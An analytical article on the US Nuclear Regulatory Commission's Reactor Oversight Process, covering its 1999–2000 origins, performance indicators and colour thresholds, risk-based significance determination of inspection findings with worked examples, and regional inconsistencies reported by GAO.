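The commissioners approved the concept in early 1999, but with reservations. In the votes collected in NRC's *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (1999), Commissioner Greta Dicus objected that unplanned scrams would not count as unacceptable until a plant had more than 25 in 7,000 hours of operation, which is less than ten months of running. The staff had noted that no plant could realistically reach that threshold. Several indicators, including those for security and emergency preparedness, had no unacceptable level. Commissioner Jeffrey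 Merrifield worried that an annual briefing focused on the worst plants would turn into another watch list. The Commission abolished the original watch list in April (Vietti-Cook, *Staff Requirements*, 1999).

In a second round of votes, in NRC's *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements (Follow-up to SECY-99-007)* (1999), Edward McGaffigan concluded that "this really is a performance indicator dominated process", because he had learned that only about ten inspection findings a year were likely to affect the assessments. He said the NRC needed to be confident in the indicators, since licensees might try to manage them. Jackson pointed out that the method for ranking findings seemed able to assess only equipment problems, and not, for example, operators asleep on duty.

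The commissioners also disagreed about minor findings. Jackson and McGaffigan wanted the staff to keep studying whether many of them could together reveal a serious weakness. Merrifield feared that this would distract inspectors, and Diaz thought it unnecessary. Dicus sided with them, forming a majority, and the Commission told the staff to stop the study but to make sure that the process could catch the breakdown of a whole program, such as corrective action.

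The pilot ran from 30 May to 27 November 1999 at 13 reactors. They included Salem and Cooper, two of the three troubled plants in GAO's 1997 study, along with Hope Creek, FitzPatrick, Shearon Harris, Sequoyah, Prairie Island, Quad Cities and Fort Calhoun. *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (Travers 2000) reported that every licensee delivered its indicators on time. Most errors in the indicators were minor and came from old data or ambiguous definitions, but some plants had substantial errors that continued for some time. The staff clarified the instructions, extended the reporting deadline from 14 to 21 days after each quarter, and dropped an indicator of containment leakage.

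Some regional staff doubted that the process would reveal a decline before a plant had lost much of its safety margin. Travers attributed these doubts partly to inexperience with problem plants under the new system and expected them to fade. The pilot could not settle the question because it triggered only two supplemental inspections, each for a single White result, and the staff had not finished the procedures for responding to events and for overseeing long shutdowns. The staff had meant the pilot only to show that the indicators and procedures were workable, not to test the concept. McGaffigan had objected to this in his 1999 vote because he thought the concept still needed testing.

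### The launch and the four aims

All five commissioners voted to go ahead. Their comments, in NRC's *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (2000), show that they regarded the process as unfinished. Richard Meserve, the new chairman, asked for indicators that would give warning before performance declined, and wanted managers to take the inspectors' doubts seriously. Merrifield and McGaffigan wanted departures from the Action Matrix to be rare and well explained. Two weeks before the vote, NEI had written that counting manual scrams might discourage operators from shutting down a reactor. The commissioners kept manual scrams in the indicator and ordered a prompt review.

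Diaz feared that subjectivity would "creep back" if inspectors could write about poor culture or weak programs at a plant with no significant findings. The Commission let them record such observations, but the staff could act on them only after showing a clear and strong link to a significant finding or a degraded indicator. This requirement made it harder for the NRC to act on an inspector's early warning, the kind it had been slow to use at Millstone.

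The process began on 2 April 2000 at every operating commercial plant except D.C. Cook in Michigan, which had been shut down for a long time. The NRC announced the formal end of SALP, which it had suspended in late 1998 (NRC, 2000). It would replace SALP with quarterly results on its website and an annual letter to each licensee.

During the pilot, NRC asked the public how well the new process met four aims:

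- to maintain safety
- to enhance public confidence in the agency
- to improve effectiveness, efficiency and realism by focusing resources on the issues with the greatest risk
- to reduce unnecessary regulatory burden, both for licensees and for the NRC.

In its current basis document, the NRC describes the second aim as increasing openness. Openness is easier to increase than public trust, because an agency can publish more without becoming more trusted.

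The aims can also conflict. One of the staff's criteria for a successful pilot was a 15% cut in inspection resources. Jackson objected in her 1999 vote that the risks should determine how much inspection a plant needed, and that the staff should be as willing to accept a 15% increase as a 15% cut.

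## The performance indicators and their thresholds

The 1999 design reduced inspection in areas that an indicator could cover, so the NRC's choice of indicators and thresholds mattered a great deal. Licensees report the data voluntarily. In *Voluntary Submission of Performance Indicator Data* (2000), the NRC asked them to start on 21 April 2000. A licensee that stopped reporting would presumably get more inspection, since inspectors cover any area that has no indicator.

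NEI and the NRC jointly write the rules for counting, and NEI publishes them as a guideline. According to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*, licensees have used the eighth edition since 1 January 2025. When the rules are unclear, for instance on whether a shutdown counts as a scram, the NRC and the industry discuss the case at public meetings and the NRC posts the answer. The NRC's *Archived FAQs*, a collection of the older answers, runs to 176 pages.

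### What makes a good indicator

NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the six properties that the agency's task group looked for. An indicator should:

- be capable of objective measurement
- allow a threshold, informed by risk, to guide what the NRC and the licensee do
- provide a reasonable sample of performance in its area
- be a valid and verifiable sign of that performance
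- encourage appropriate actions by the licensee and the NRC
- leave enough time to correct a problem before it poses an undue risk to the public.

It is hard to design an indicator that is objective and also gives early warning. The task group considered counting how many emergency-planning problems a licensee fixed on time, which might have shown that a corrective action program was beginning to weaken. It dropped the idea because sites kept their records differently and had no common definition of "on time". It also rejected a count of training sessions because people can attend training and still perform badly.

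The group also dropped safety system actuations, one of the NRC's eight older indicators, because it added no new information. In a trial on past data, only one plant had enough actuations to turn White, and that plant was already White for sudden power changes. A stricter limit would have flagged five more plants, but other indicators had already flagged the three that were on the watch list.

### The current set

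The table gives the indicators in force since January 2025. The seventh edition of the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) covers the same indicators, plus one for the reliability of warning sirens. The NRC has since retired that indicator because local authorities are expected to move to a federal alert system that does not need sirens.

| Cornerstone | Indicator | What the licensee reports | Period | White | Yellow | Red |
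| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initiating events | Unplanned scrams | Automatic and manual scrams per 7,000 critical hours | 4 quarters | > 3.0 | > 6.0 | > 25.0 |
| Initiating events | Unplanned scrams with complications | Scrams that required extra action by the operators | 4 quarters | > 1 | None | None |
| Initiating events | Unplanned power changes | Changes of more than 20% of full power, begun within 72 hours of finding a problem, per 7,000 critical hours; scrams excluded | 4 quarters | > 6 | None | None |
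| Mitigating systems | Safety system functional failures | Events or conditions that alone prevented a safety function, or could have | 4 quarters | > 6 (boiling water reactors), > 5 (pressurized water reactors) | None | None |
| Mitigating systems | Mitigating System Performance Index, for each of five systems | Estimated rise in core damage frequency per year from equipment outages and failures | 12 quarters | > 10⁻⁶, or too many component failures | > 10⁻⁵ | > 10⁻⁴ |
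| Barrier integrity | Coolant radioactivity | Highest value in the month, as a share of the licence limit | Monthly | > 50% | > 100% | None |
| Barrier integrity | Coolant leakage | Highest identified leak rate in the month, as a share of the licence limit | Monthly | > 50% | > 100% | None |
| Emergency preparedness | Drill and exercise performance | Share of key emergency decisions and notifications that were accurate and on time | 8 quarters | < 90% | < 70% | None |
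| Emergency preparedness | Drill participation | Share of key emergency staff who took part in a drill, exercise or real event | 8 quarters | < 80% | < 60% | None |
| Emergency preparedness | Facility and equipment readiness | Losses of an emergency function for more than 168 hours with no substitute in place | 1 quarter | 1 or more | 3 or more | None |
| Occupational radiation safety | Exposure control | Lapses in controlling high-radiation areas, plus unintended exposures | 4 quarters | > 2 | > 5 | None |
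| Public radiation safety | Effluent releases | Releases above set quarterly doses | 4 quarters | > 1 | > 3 | None |
| Security | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

A reactor is critical when it sustains a nuclear chain reaction, and 7,000 critical hours is about 80% of the hours in a year. A scram counts as complicated if, for example, the plant loses its main feedwater supply or has to start emergency injection of water into the core. The five systems in the performance index are emergency power, high-pressure injection, two heat removal systems and cooling water. The table contains 17 indicators if each of these systems is counted separately.

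The NRC added the drill participation indicator to make sure that most of the emergency staff practise, because a licensee could score well on drill performance by sending the same coached team to one exercise a year. The industry objected that the new indicator measured only activity and that no regulation required it. A licensee can raise a falling drill performance score by scheduling extra drills. NRC staff discussed capping the number of drills that count, but decided against it because they wanted licensees to practise more.

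### Working out a scram rate

The licensee adds up the unplanned scrams of the last four quarters, multiplies by 7,000 and divides by the number of hours that the reactor was critical over the same period. A reactor with three scrams in 6,500 critical hours has a rate of

3 × 7,000 / 6,500 = 3.2

This is above 3.0, so the indicator is White. If the same reactor had run for the whole year, 8,760 hours, three scrams would have given a rate of 2.4, which is Green. A fourth scram would have raised the rate to 3.2 and turned the indicator White. Using a rate makes plants with different operating hours comparable, but scram counts are so small that one scram can change the colour.

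Chance therefore has a large effect on the indicator's color. Suppose a reactor runs all year and its scrams occur at random, once a year on average. It has about a 2% chance of four or more scrams in a given year, so its indicator will rarely turn White by bad luck. If poor maintenance triples the average to three a year, the chance of four or more is still only about 35%, and the indicator would stay Green in most years.

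That insensitivity matters less if ordinary scrams add little to the risk of an accident, as the higher thresholds imply. A reactor would turn Red only after more than 25 scrams in 7,000 hours, or about one every 12 days. Commissioner Dicus objected to this figure in 1999. The NRC chose it because it estimated that scrams at that rate would raise core damage frequency by 10⁻⁴ a year. Divided by 25, that is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, or a four-in-a-million chance of core damage per scram.

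### How the NRC set the thresholds

The Green/White threshold separates normal performance from unusual performance. NEI gave the NRC charts of the highest value that each plant had recorded for each indicator. The staff picked a number with no more than two significant figures that would put about 95% of plants in the Green band. They preferred this to setting the threshold two standard deviations above the average, because a few very bad plants would raise both figures and make the threshold more lenient. Counting plants avoids this because it does not matter how far the worst plants are beyond the threshold. As a check, the staff put the threshold values into a sample of risk models and found that core damage frequency rose by less than 10⁻⁵ a year.

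The staff used a different method for unplanned power changes and safety system failures. They took the industry average from July 1995 to June 1997 and added one standard deviation, which is open to the same objection. After reviewing more data in 2000, they lowered the threshold for power changes from 8 to 6 and raised the threshold for safety system failures at boiling water reactors from 5 to 6.

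A threshold based on the plants of the 1990s becomes easier to meet as the industry improves, whereas the cut-off for Arthur Andersen's trial score, set at twice the current average, would have tightened. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026), the NRC's top staff official, found that the average yearly number of indicators greater than Green was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014, and attributed this to better performance. All the exceptions in the later decade involved plant transients, which are disturbances such as scrams and sudden power changes. The barrier, emergency and radiation indicators therefore seem to have stayed Green at every plant for ten years. This may reflect good performance, but it also means that those indicators could not be used to distinguish between plants during that time.

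The NRC based the White/Yellow and Yellow/Red thresholds on estimated risk where it could. It had no numerical definition of unacceptable risk, so it borrowed one from its guide for licensees who want to change their plants. Under that guide, the NRC may accept a change that raises core damage frequency by between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ a year, but not one that raises it by more. The guide covers permanent changes, whereas a licensee can correct poor performance, for example by repairing a pump or retraining a crew. NRC staff argued that uncorrected poor performance would also raise the risk permanently.

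They therefore set the White/Yellow threshold at an increase in core damage frequency (ΔCDF) of 10⁻⁵ a year, and the Yellow/Red threshold at 10⁻⁴, which they judged would reflect truly unacceptable performance. An average American plant has a core damage frequency near 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, so an increase at the White/Yellow threshold raises its estimated risk by a fifth, and one at the Yellow/Red threshold triples it. The NRC maintains that even a plant in the Red band has some margin before it poses an undue risk to the public.

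Analysts converted these risk figures into counts of scrams or hours of equipment downtime using probabilistic risk assessments. They used seven simplified NRC models and six licensee models, and NEI supplied results from twelve more. In each model they raised the value behind an indicator, such as the scram rate, to find where core damage frequency rose by 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴. In some cases even a large change in the value hardly affected core damage frequency, so the staff had to find another basis for the threshold.

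### Why most indicators cannot turn Red

Only the scram rate and the Mitigating System Performance Index have all four colours. Unplanned power changes and safety system failures stop at White because the staff could not connect them directly to risk. The staff kept these two indicators because they had matched plants' overall performance well in the past and seemed to give early warning of scrams and equipment trouble. Complicated scrams also stop at White. The NRC set that threshold to identify unusual plants, and when it tested the threshold on scram data from 1995 to 2000, about 5% of the industry fell in the White band.

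Yellow is the most serious rating for the barrier indicators. Their thresholds are 50% and 100% of limits in the plant's technical specifications, the operating rules in its licence. A Red band would add little because a plant that exceeds one of these limits must shut down within a short time.

The emergency and radiation indicators have no Red band because the NRC found no level of poor performance that would justify a mandatory shutdown on grounds of risk. It expected that the licensee's corrections, more NRC attention and, if necessary, formal orders would stop a decline. For drill performance, the staff also said that inspectors should decide whether a problem is that serious, instead of relying on voluntary indicators.

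Some of these thresholds have a weak statistical basis. For drill performance, the NRC used inspection reports on emergency exercises between 1994 and 1997. The reports did not record successes, so the staff assumed that a decision had gone well unless an inspector had criticised it. They estimated 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96%. They took the square root of the success rate as its standard deviation, which gave 9.7 percentage points. Subtracting one standard deviation from the success rate gave about 87%, which they rounded up to 90% for the White threshold, and subtracting three gave 67%, which they rounded up to 70% for Yellow.

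The NRC admits that its use of the standard deviation here may not be rigorous, and it is in fact wrong. The staff expected about 60 opportunities per plant each year, or 120 over the two years that the indicator covers. If each opportunity has an independent 96% chance of success, the standard deviation of the success rate is under two percentage points. Three standard deviations below the average is about 91%, so a plant has to perform much worse than usual to fall below 90%, and 70% is far below anything that chance would produce. Failures probably cluster in particular drills, which would widen the spread somewhat. The 90% threshold may be sensible, but it rests on the judgement of a group of federal, state and industry experts, who endorsed it as a high standard, rather than on the calculation.

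The NRC had no historical data for drill participation. It proposed a threshold of 80%, which the industry accepted but some NRC inspectors thought was too lenient to be meaningful.

### The Mitigating System Performance Index

The original indicators for mitigating systems measured the share of time that safety equipment was unavailable. Their thresholds were fixed percentages for broad classes of plant, such as 2.5% for emergency power. In March 1999 the staff raised the emergency power threshold to 3.8%, or two weeks a year, because some licences let a generator stay out of service for that long. A year later, after looking at more data, they returned it to 2.5%.

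The same percentage of lost time also matters more at some plants than at others. Losing one generator for a week hardly matters at a plant that has four and can manage with one, but it matters much more at a plant with two.

The old indicators also handled breakdowns badly. When a pump fails a test, it may have been broken since it last passed one, perhaps months earlier. Licensees at first counted some of the hours in between, called "fault exposure" hours, as unavailable time. A later edition of the guideline excluded these hours for equipment that failed on demand. Until the NRC had a reliability indicator, it would assess such failures as inspection findings.

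In April 2006 the NRC and the industry replaced these indicators with the Mitigating System Performance Index. It combines two quantities. Unavailability is the share of time that equipment is out of service, for instance for maintenance. Unreliability is the chance that it fails when the plant needs it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the unavailability and unreliability of the system's equipment over the last 12 quarters.
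2. Subtract the baseline values, which represent normal performance.
3. Multiply each difference by a weight from the plant's own risk model: the amount by which core damage frequency would rise if the equipment went from never failing to always failing.
4. Add up the results for the system.

The sum is an estimate of ΔCDF, so the indicator turns White at 10⁻⁶ a year, Yellow at 10⁻⁵ and Red at 10⁻⁴.

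The imaginary plant with two backup generators can serve as an example. With one generator permanently broken, its core damage frequency from loss of grid power was 10⁻⁴ a year. If that generator always worked, this part of the risk would be zero, so the generator's weight is 10⁻⁴. Suppose the other generator performs exactly at its baseline, while this one does slightly worse than normal in both respects:

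| Quantity | Baseline | Measured | Difference | Difference × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unavailability | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.006 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Unreliability | 2.0% | 2.7% | 0.007 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Index | | | | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The index is above 10⁻⁶, so the indicator is White. Neither the extra maintenance, about 50 hours a year, nor the extra failures alone would have raised the index above that threshold.

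The weights account for differences between plants, but they can also keep the index from reflecting repeated failures of a low-weight component. A pump with a weight of 10⁻⁶ could fail every test and still not push the index over the White threshold, because the difference in step 2 cannot be more than 1. The guideline therefore also sets limits on component failures, and a system that exceeds one turns White whatever its index. Differences can also be negative, so a generator that performs better than its baseline can partly offset a neighbouring generator's poor performance in the index.

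Under this method, the weight given to a licensee's failures depends partly on the licensee's own risk model. A mistake in the model can therefore change an indicator's colour without any change in the equipment. The NRC's list of rulings for the guideline's eighth edition includes one on a modelling error at D.C. Cook that affected the index.

### The trial on 17 plants

NEI first tested its proposed indicators on eight watch list plants and eight others that it rated excellent, average or declining. It concluded that the indicators could distinguish levels of performance, though most of the useful information came from safety system failures and power changes. The NRC then tested its own set on 17 reactors, grouped by how its senior managers had rated them.

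| Managers' rating | Reactors |
| --- | --- |
| Superior | Callaway, Vogtle 1 and 2 |
| Average | Davis-Besse, Point Beach 1 and 2, Three Mile Island 1 |
| Declining | Hope Creek, Cooper, both D.C. Cook reactors |
| Watch list | All three Millstone reactors, Maine Yankee, Crystal River, Indian Point 3 |

The staff wanted to know whether the indicators matched the ratings, whether they worsened before the managers acted, and whether they gave proper warning instead of jumping straight from Green to Red. The indicators work poorly for average plants. This limits their usefulness, because a regulator needs to notice when an ordinary plant starts to get worse and seldom needs help telling the best plants from the worst.

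Unplanned power changes and safety system failures, two of the indicators that stop at White, again agreed best with the managers' ratings. The indicators that can turn Red are more firmly tied to accident risk, but they seem to have matched experienced people's opinions of the plants less closely. The NRC may have been right not to set Yellow and Red thresholds for indicators it could not translate into risk, but as a result, no number of unplanned power changes can show more than the mildest level of concern.

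Some plants had poor ratings because of design faults or other problems that no valid indicator covered. Millstone, for instance, had run outside its approved design for years. A design fault in standby equipment may not cause a scram, power change or failed test until an accident puts the equipment to full use, and the staff expected inspectors to find such faults.

Davis-Besse's place in the average group shows why the managers' ratings were a poor standard for the trial. In 2002 workers discovered severe corrosion there that had gone on for years. If the indicators had singled out Davis-Besse as a bad plant in 1999, the staff would have scored that as an error.

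The NRC checked the radiation and emergency indicators separately. For effluent releases, it had data on 11 plants with a reputation for poor control and six with a reputation for good control. Four of the 11 poor plants turned White, and none of the good ones did. In this small sample, a White result was a reliable sign of poor control, but a Green result was little evidence of good control.

### Proposals to remove two indicators

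The NRC planned a new set of indicators in 2025 but soon decided to review the existing ones case by case instead. Benney (2026), in *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting*, records that NEI then proposed eliminating two of them, scrams with complications and the Mitigating System Performance Index. NEI had earlier recommended revising or replacing the index, according to NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Enhancement Performance Indicators*, which was written for a review due to run through 2020.

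In NEI's *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, Riti (2026) argues that the count of complicated scrams is redundant because the ordinary scram rate already includes them and NRC inspectors follow up every unplanned scram. The definition also causes confusion, and four of the eight questions that licensees had submitted about the indicators since 2022 concerned this one. Riti adds that its threshold has no direct basis in risk and that the indicator does not suit newer reactors, whose safety systems work differently.

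A complicated scram does count in both indicators, but the two are not equally sensitive. Two complicated scrams in a year turn a plant White, while a plant that runs all year needs four ordinary ones. When the NRC developed the complicated-scram indicator, it tested it against accident sequence precursors, which are events that raised the estimated chance of core damage above a set level. The indicator picked up every precursor from 2003 to mid-2004 that involved a scram and had enough information to judge. Without this indicator, a plant with two complicated scrams and no others would be Green on every scram indicator, and any further response would depend on what inspectors found.

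NRC's *ROP Task Force FAQ/Whitepaper Log* (2026) listed both proposals as under review in April. In late August, NRC's inspection manual still listed the December 2024 edition of the basis document as current (NRC, 2026). If NRC accepts both proposals, the scram rate will be the only public indicator that can turn Red.

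## How inspection findings are given a colour

A performance indicator gets its colour from simple arithmetic. An inspection finding takes more work because NRC staff have to establish what went wrong, whether the licensee was at fault and how much the fault could have mattered. Most findings matter little. Of the about 12,000 that the NRC recorded from 2000 to 2012, only about 2% were worse than Green or involved a comparably serious violation, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013).

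### From a problem to a finding

Suppose an inspector learns that a backup generator has failed a test. The NRC calls the broken generator a degraded condition. The inspector has to identify the performance deficiency behind it, such as a maintenance procedure that left out a step. The NRC defines a performance deficiency as a licensee's failure to meet a requirement or standard, when the licensee could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. The licensee may have set the standard itself, so a deficiency need not break any rule.

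The deficiency must also be a "proximate cause" of the condition, meaning that it contributed significantly. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) lets staff use reasonable judgement in deciding this, since a rigorous analysis of root causes might take the licensee months. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, for example, an operator using an unsuitable procedure caused a scram in which Unit 2 also lost its normal means of removing heat. The NRC's letter to the licensee traced the event to the procedure.

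If a part breaks at random despite good maintenance, there is no deficiency and so no finding, however dangerous the fault. The NRC counts such failures as part of the normal risk of running a complex plant and deals with them in other ways, such as reconsidering its rules. A plant's colours therefore describe the licensee's performance and can leave out some of the risk the plant ran.

The inspector must then decide whether the deficiency is more than minor. Until the NRC revised this screen in 2026, inspectors asked whether the deficiency could reasonably be viewed as a precursor to a significant event, whether it could lead to a more significant safety concern if left uncorrected, and whether it had adversely affected a cornerstone objective. A "yes" to any of these questions made it a finding. Inspectors could also compare the case with published examples. GAO describes a typical minor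 issue, in which a licensee misses an hourly update to a state agency during an event but the agency can still do its job.

The NRC does not give minor deficiencies a colour. Two of the screening questions were about what could happen, so the answers depended partly on how far ahead an inspector looked. King reports that NRC staff considered the questions open to interpretation. Inspectors may also drop an issue that would be Green at worst if it is unclear which rules apply and finding out would take a lot of work.

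### Estimating the risk

The inspector assigns the problem to one cornerstone, then uses a short questionnaire in the NRC's *Initial Characterization of Performance Deficiencies* (2026) to choose a guide for evaluating it. For most equipment problems at a running reactor, the guide is a further set of screening questions. In the edition from NRC (2020), the answers determine whether the finding is Green or needs to be evaluated with another guide or a detailed risk evaluation.

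A senior reactor analyst usually does the detailed evaluation with a computer model of the plant. Analysts are experienced inspectors who have spent another 18 to 24 months learning risk analysis. The NRC doesn't want untrained staff to use these models as a "black box", trusting the results without understanding them. The analyst compares the estimated increase in risk with the bands in the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026):

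| Colour | Significance | ΔCDF per year | ΔLERF per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Very low | Up to 10⁻⁶ | Up to 10⁻⁷ |
| White | Low | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁷, up to 10⁻⁶ |
| Yellow | Moderate | Above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ |
| Red | High | Above 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁵ |

A finding can reach a colour on either measure, core damage or large early release. The limits for large early releases are ten times lower because such a release would harm the public more than core damage inside a sound containment. The NRC's descriptions of the colours have become milder over time. In 2013 it called White "low to moderate" and Yellow "substantial".

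ΔCDF is an average over a year. If a fault lasted for a fraction *f* of the year, then

new CDF = *f* × (CDF with the fault) + (1 − *f*) × (normal CDF)

ΔCDF = new CDF − normal CDF = *f* × (CDF with the fault − normal CDF)

(The NRC's own version prints *f* in both terms of the first line, evidently by mistake, since the text describes a weighted average.)

Suppose the generator was unavailable for 30 days and raised the core damage frequency by 10⁻⁴ a year while it was out. This is about the increase caused by one broken generator at the imaginary plant described earlier. The result is

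ΔCDF = 10⁻⁴ × 30/365 = 8 × 10⁻⁶

and the finding is White. At this plant, the finding would be Green for an outage of up to three and a half days and Yellow for one of 37 days or more.

The NRC counts the whole time that the generator could not do its job, including repair time. If the 30 days left out a ten-day repair, adding those ten days makes the finding Yellow. The colour can be lower if the crew might have got the broken generator running in a real emergency. The more likely they were to do so before the core was damaged, the less the fault added to the risk.

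| Assumption | Calculation | ΔCDF per year | Colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Out for 30 days, no emergency repair | 10⁻⁴ × 30/365 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | White |
| Another 10 days for the repair | 10⁻⁴ × 40/365 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Yellow |
| Out for 30 days, but the crew could repair it in time in nine emergencies out of ten | 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 × 30/365 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | Green |

The licensee made the same mistake in all three rows. The last row depends on an estimate of how well people would have worked in a blackout that never happened, and that estimate is hard to prove or disprove.

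Sometimes a deficiency causes an upset directly, as at Peach Bottom. The analyst then gives the upset a probability of 1, because it happened, and estimates the probability that it would have led to core damage. If a worker's mistake had cut the imaginary plant off from the grid, that probability would be 1 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 4 × 10⁻⁵. The plant's normal risk is much smaller, and subtracting it would leave the finding Yellow, even if both generators had started. If the generators failed together as often as in the earlier table, the probability would be 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the finding would be Red.

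Analysts assess separate findings one at a time, which can hide a dangerous combination. Suppose two unrelated mistakes disabled both of the imaginary plant's generators for the same 30 days. Analysts would assume in each calculation that the other generator was in its normal state, so the NRC would issue two White findings. But with both generators broken, the core damage frequency was 0.05 × 1 × 1 × 0.1, or 5 × 10⁻³ a year, and 30 days at that level gives a ΔCDF of 4 × 10⁻⁴, four times the Red threshold. If a single bad procedure had disabled both generators, the NRC would have assessed both failures together and issued a Red finding. The agency relies on the Action Matrix to combine separate findings, and its staff can depart from the matrix if the resulting response seems wrong.

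### The panel, the conference and the letter

A second analyst reviews the evaluation, and then a panel of four managers decides on a colour. The NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2024) gives one vote each to the office responsible for the finding (usually the region), the inspection programme, the relevant technical division and the enforcement office. All four must at least generally accept the decision. If they can't agree, they meet again, typically within two weeks. If they still can't agree, the dispute goes to their superiors. The panel can settle a straightforward White finding by email, but not a Yellow or Red one.

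If the panel chooses Green, the process ends. Otherwise the NRC sends the licensee a letter with a preliminary colour. When the staff lack information that could move the result across several thresholds, the NRC gives the result only as "greater than Green" and lists what it needs to know. The NRC sent such a letter to a plant that had lost its cooling system early in a shutdown. The operators had restored cooling well before the water could boil, and the NRC acknowledged that the event had no actual safety consequences. The preliminary result reflected what could have happened if the operators had not restored cooling.

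The licensee can accept the preliminary colour, reply in writing or present its case at a regulatory conference, which is normally open to the public. At a conference on the generator, it might bring maintenance records to show when the fault began, or evidence that its crews could make the repair quickly. The panel considers any new evidence before the NRC sends a final letter with the colour and the reasons for it. A licensee that still disagrees can appeal only if it meets certain conditions.

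### Findings without a risk model

A model of core damage can't measure the significance of a missing guard or of workers receiving too much radiation. For emergency preparedness, security and the two radiation cornerstones, the NRC therefore has separate guides, which mostly use fixed criteria instead of ΔCDF. GAO explains that where risk calculations were impossible, panels of experts set the colour thresholds based on operating experience and how strongly they thought the NRC should respond to each type of failure.

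For emergency preparedness, inspectors look at whether the licensee failed to meet an NRC planning standard, whether that standard is among those the NRC considers most important to risk, and whether the licensee mishandled a real event. The guide for workers' radiation safety covers excessive exposures, poor planning of work in radioactive areas and anything that prevented the licensee from measuring a dose. The public radiation guide covers releases, environmental monitoring and the control and transport of radioactive material.

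The NRC judges security deficiencies against the "design basis threat", the attack that a plant must be able to defeat. Its *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026) sets out how, but the NRC keeps the guides for mock attacks and cybersecurity secret.

A finding about an emergency drill and one about a generator can both be White because the NRC thinks they call for a similar response, even though they do not represent the same chance of an accident. The NRC can change a threshold set by expert judgement without a new estimate of risk. King attributes part of the fall in findings worse than Green since 2015 to a re-evaluation of the security thresholds, though plant modifications accounted for much more of it.

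The NRC has a method based on qualitative criteria for assessing problems that none of the guides can handle. The staff need the panel's approval to use this method unless a guide explicitly calls for it.

### Delay, assumptions and bargaining

Critics complain that the process is slow, that it depends on contested assumptions and that licensees can negotiate the result. The NRC aims to issue the final letter within 255 days of identifying the problem, although the system updates its assessments every quarter. Complicated cases can take longer. The agency has rewritten its guidance several times since 2005 to speed up decisions, and it acknowledges that extra rounds of analysis have often taken more resources than the results justified.

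The main defence of a slow decision is that licensees usually correct the immediate problem as soon as they learn of it, so the plant isn't left at risk while the staff decide on a colour. This is true of a broken generator, which workers can repair in days, but less so of the poor maintenance that broke it. A late decision can delay the supplemental inspection that would look into such causes.

The NRC accepts that its estimates require judgement. Findings vary so much that analysts need what the NRC calls "skill of the craft", and the staff are not obliged to prove their assumptions. They must use the most realistic assumptions they can and may not bias the result towards caution just because they are uncertain. The agency also points out that each of the middle bands spans a factor of ten, which leaves room for error. That helps when an estimate falls near the middle of a band, but the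 generator in the example was one week away from Yellow. Outsiders also have difficulty checking these judgements, because public access to the models of individual plants has been restricted since the attacks of September 2001.

Similar faults can receive different colours without the ratings being inconsistent, because their effect on safety can vary from plant to plant. NRC officials told GAO of two plants with similar faults in pumps that supply backup cooling water. One finding was Green and the other White for this reason.

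The NRC's position on the complaint about bargaining is that "no staff/licensee interactions should be construed as a negotiation". The staff alone are responsible for the colour, and if a licensee does not provide information within a reasonable time, the panel decides without it. The licensee still has an advantage, because it knows the plant best and has an incentive to look for evidence that lowers the colour. The staff must justify any result above Green, so missing evidence is likely to benefit the licensee. A regulator that wants accurate estimates cannot avoid this entirely, since much of the necessary information is in the licensee's records.

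### Regional differences in Green findings

According to the NRC's basis document, complaints of inconsistency before 2000 extended to the agency's regional offices. In a 2013 report, GAO found large regional differences again, this time in the number of findings of very low significance. GAO analysed data for 2000 to 2012, combining Green findings with Severity Level IV violations, the least serious class, which the NRC handles through a separate enforcement process.

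| Region | Reactors | Low-level findings | Per reactor | Per 1,000 inspection hours | More serious findings per reactor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I (Northeast) | 26 | 2,518 | 96.8 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| II (Southeast) | 33 | 1,885 | 57.1 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| III (Midwest) | 24 | 3,148 | 131.2 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| IV (West) | 21 | 3,225 | 153.6 | 8.1 | 2.2 |

Region IV recorded 2.7 times as many low-level findings per reactor as Region II. NRC officials suggested that some regions might inspect more, but Region IV spent only about 17% more hours per reactor than Region II. GAO also reported that findings per inspection hour per reactor differed by a factor of more than 3.5. That figure exaggerates the difference because it divides by the number of reactors after already dividing by inspection hours. Comparing findings per hour directly gives a ratio of 2.3, which is still large.

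Other explanations for the regional differences were not much better. Officials suggested that older reactors have more findings, but Region IV had more findings than Region II even though its reactors were younger on average. Region II's reactors had also spent more time under increased oversight, which should have produced more findings there. Ownership fitted the data better. In Region II, 94% of reactors belonged to companies that ran several plants and could share resources and lessons between them, compared with 24% in Region IV. Yet Region III had a larger share of such reactors than Region I and recorded more findings. GAO could not test whether plants in some regions were worse maintained, because the data were not readily available.

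Plants in the West and Southeast had almost the same rate of more serious findings, which suggests that inspectors' habits explain much of the gap. If the Western plants had been nearly three times worse, they would probably have had many more serious problems too. The numbers are small, with 46 serious findings in Region IV and 64 in Region II. Headquarters also reviews serious findings much more closely, which should make the regions more consistent. Some NRC officials, including resident inspectors in Region IV, told GAO that their region pursued low-level findings more aggressively and that managers interpreted "more than minor" differently. Regions could also record related issues as one finding or as many.

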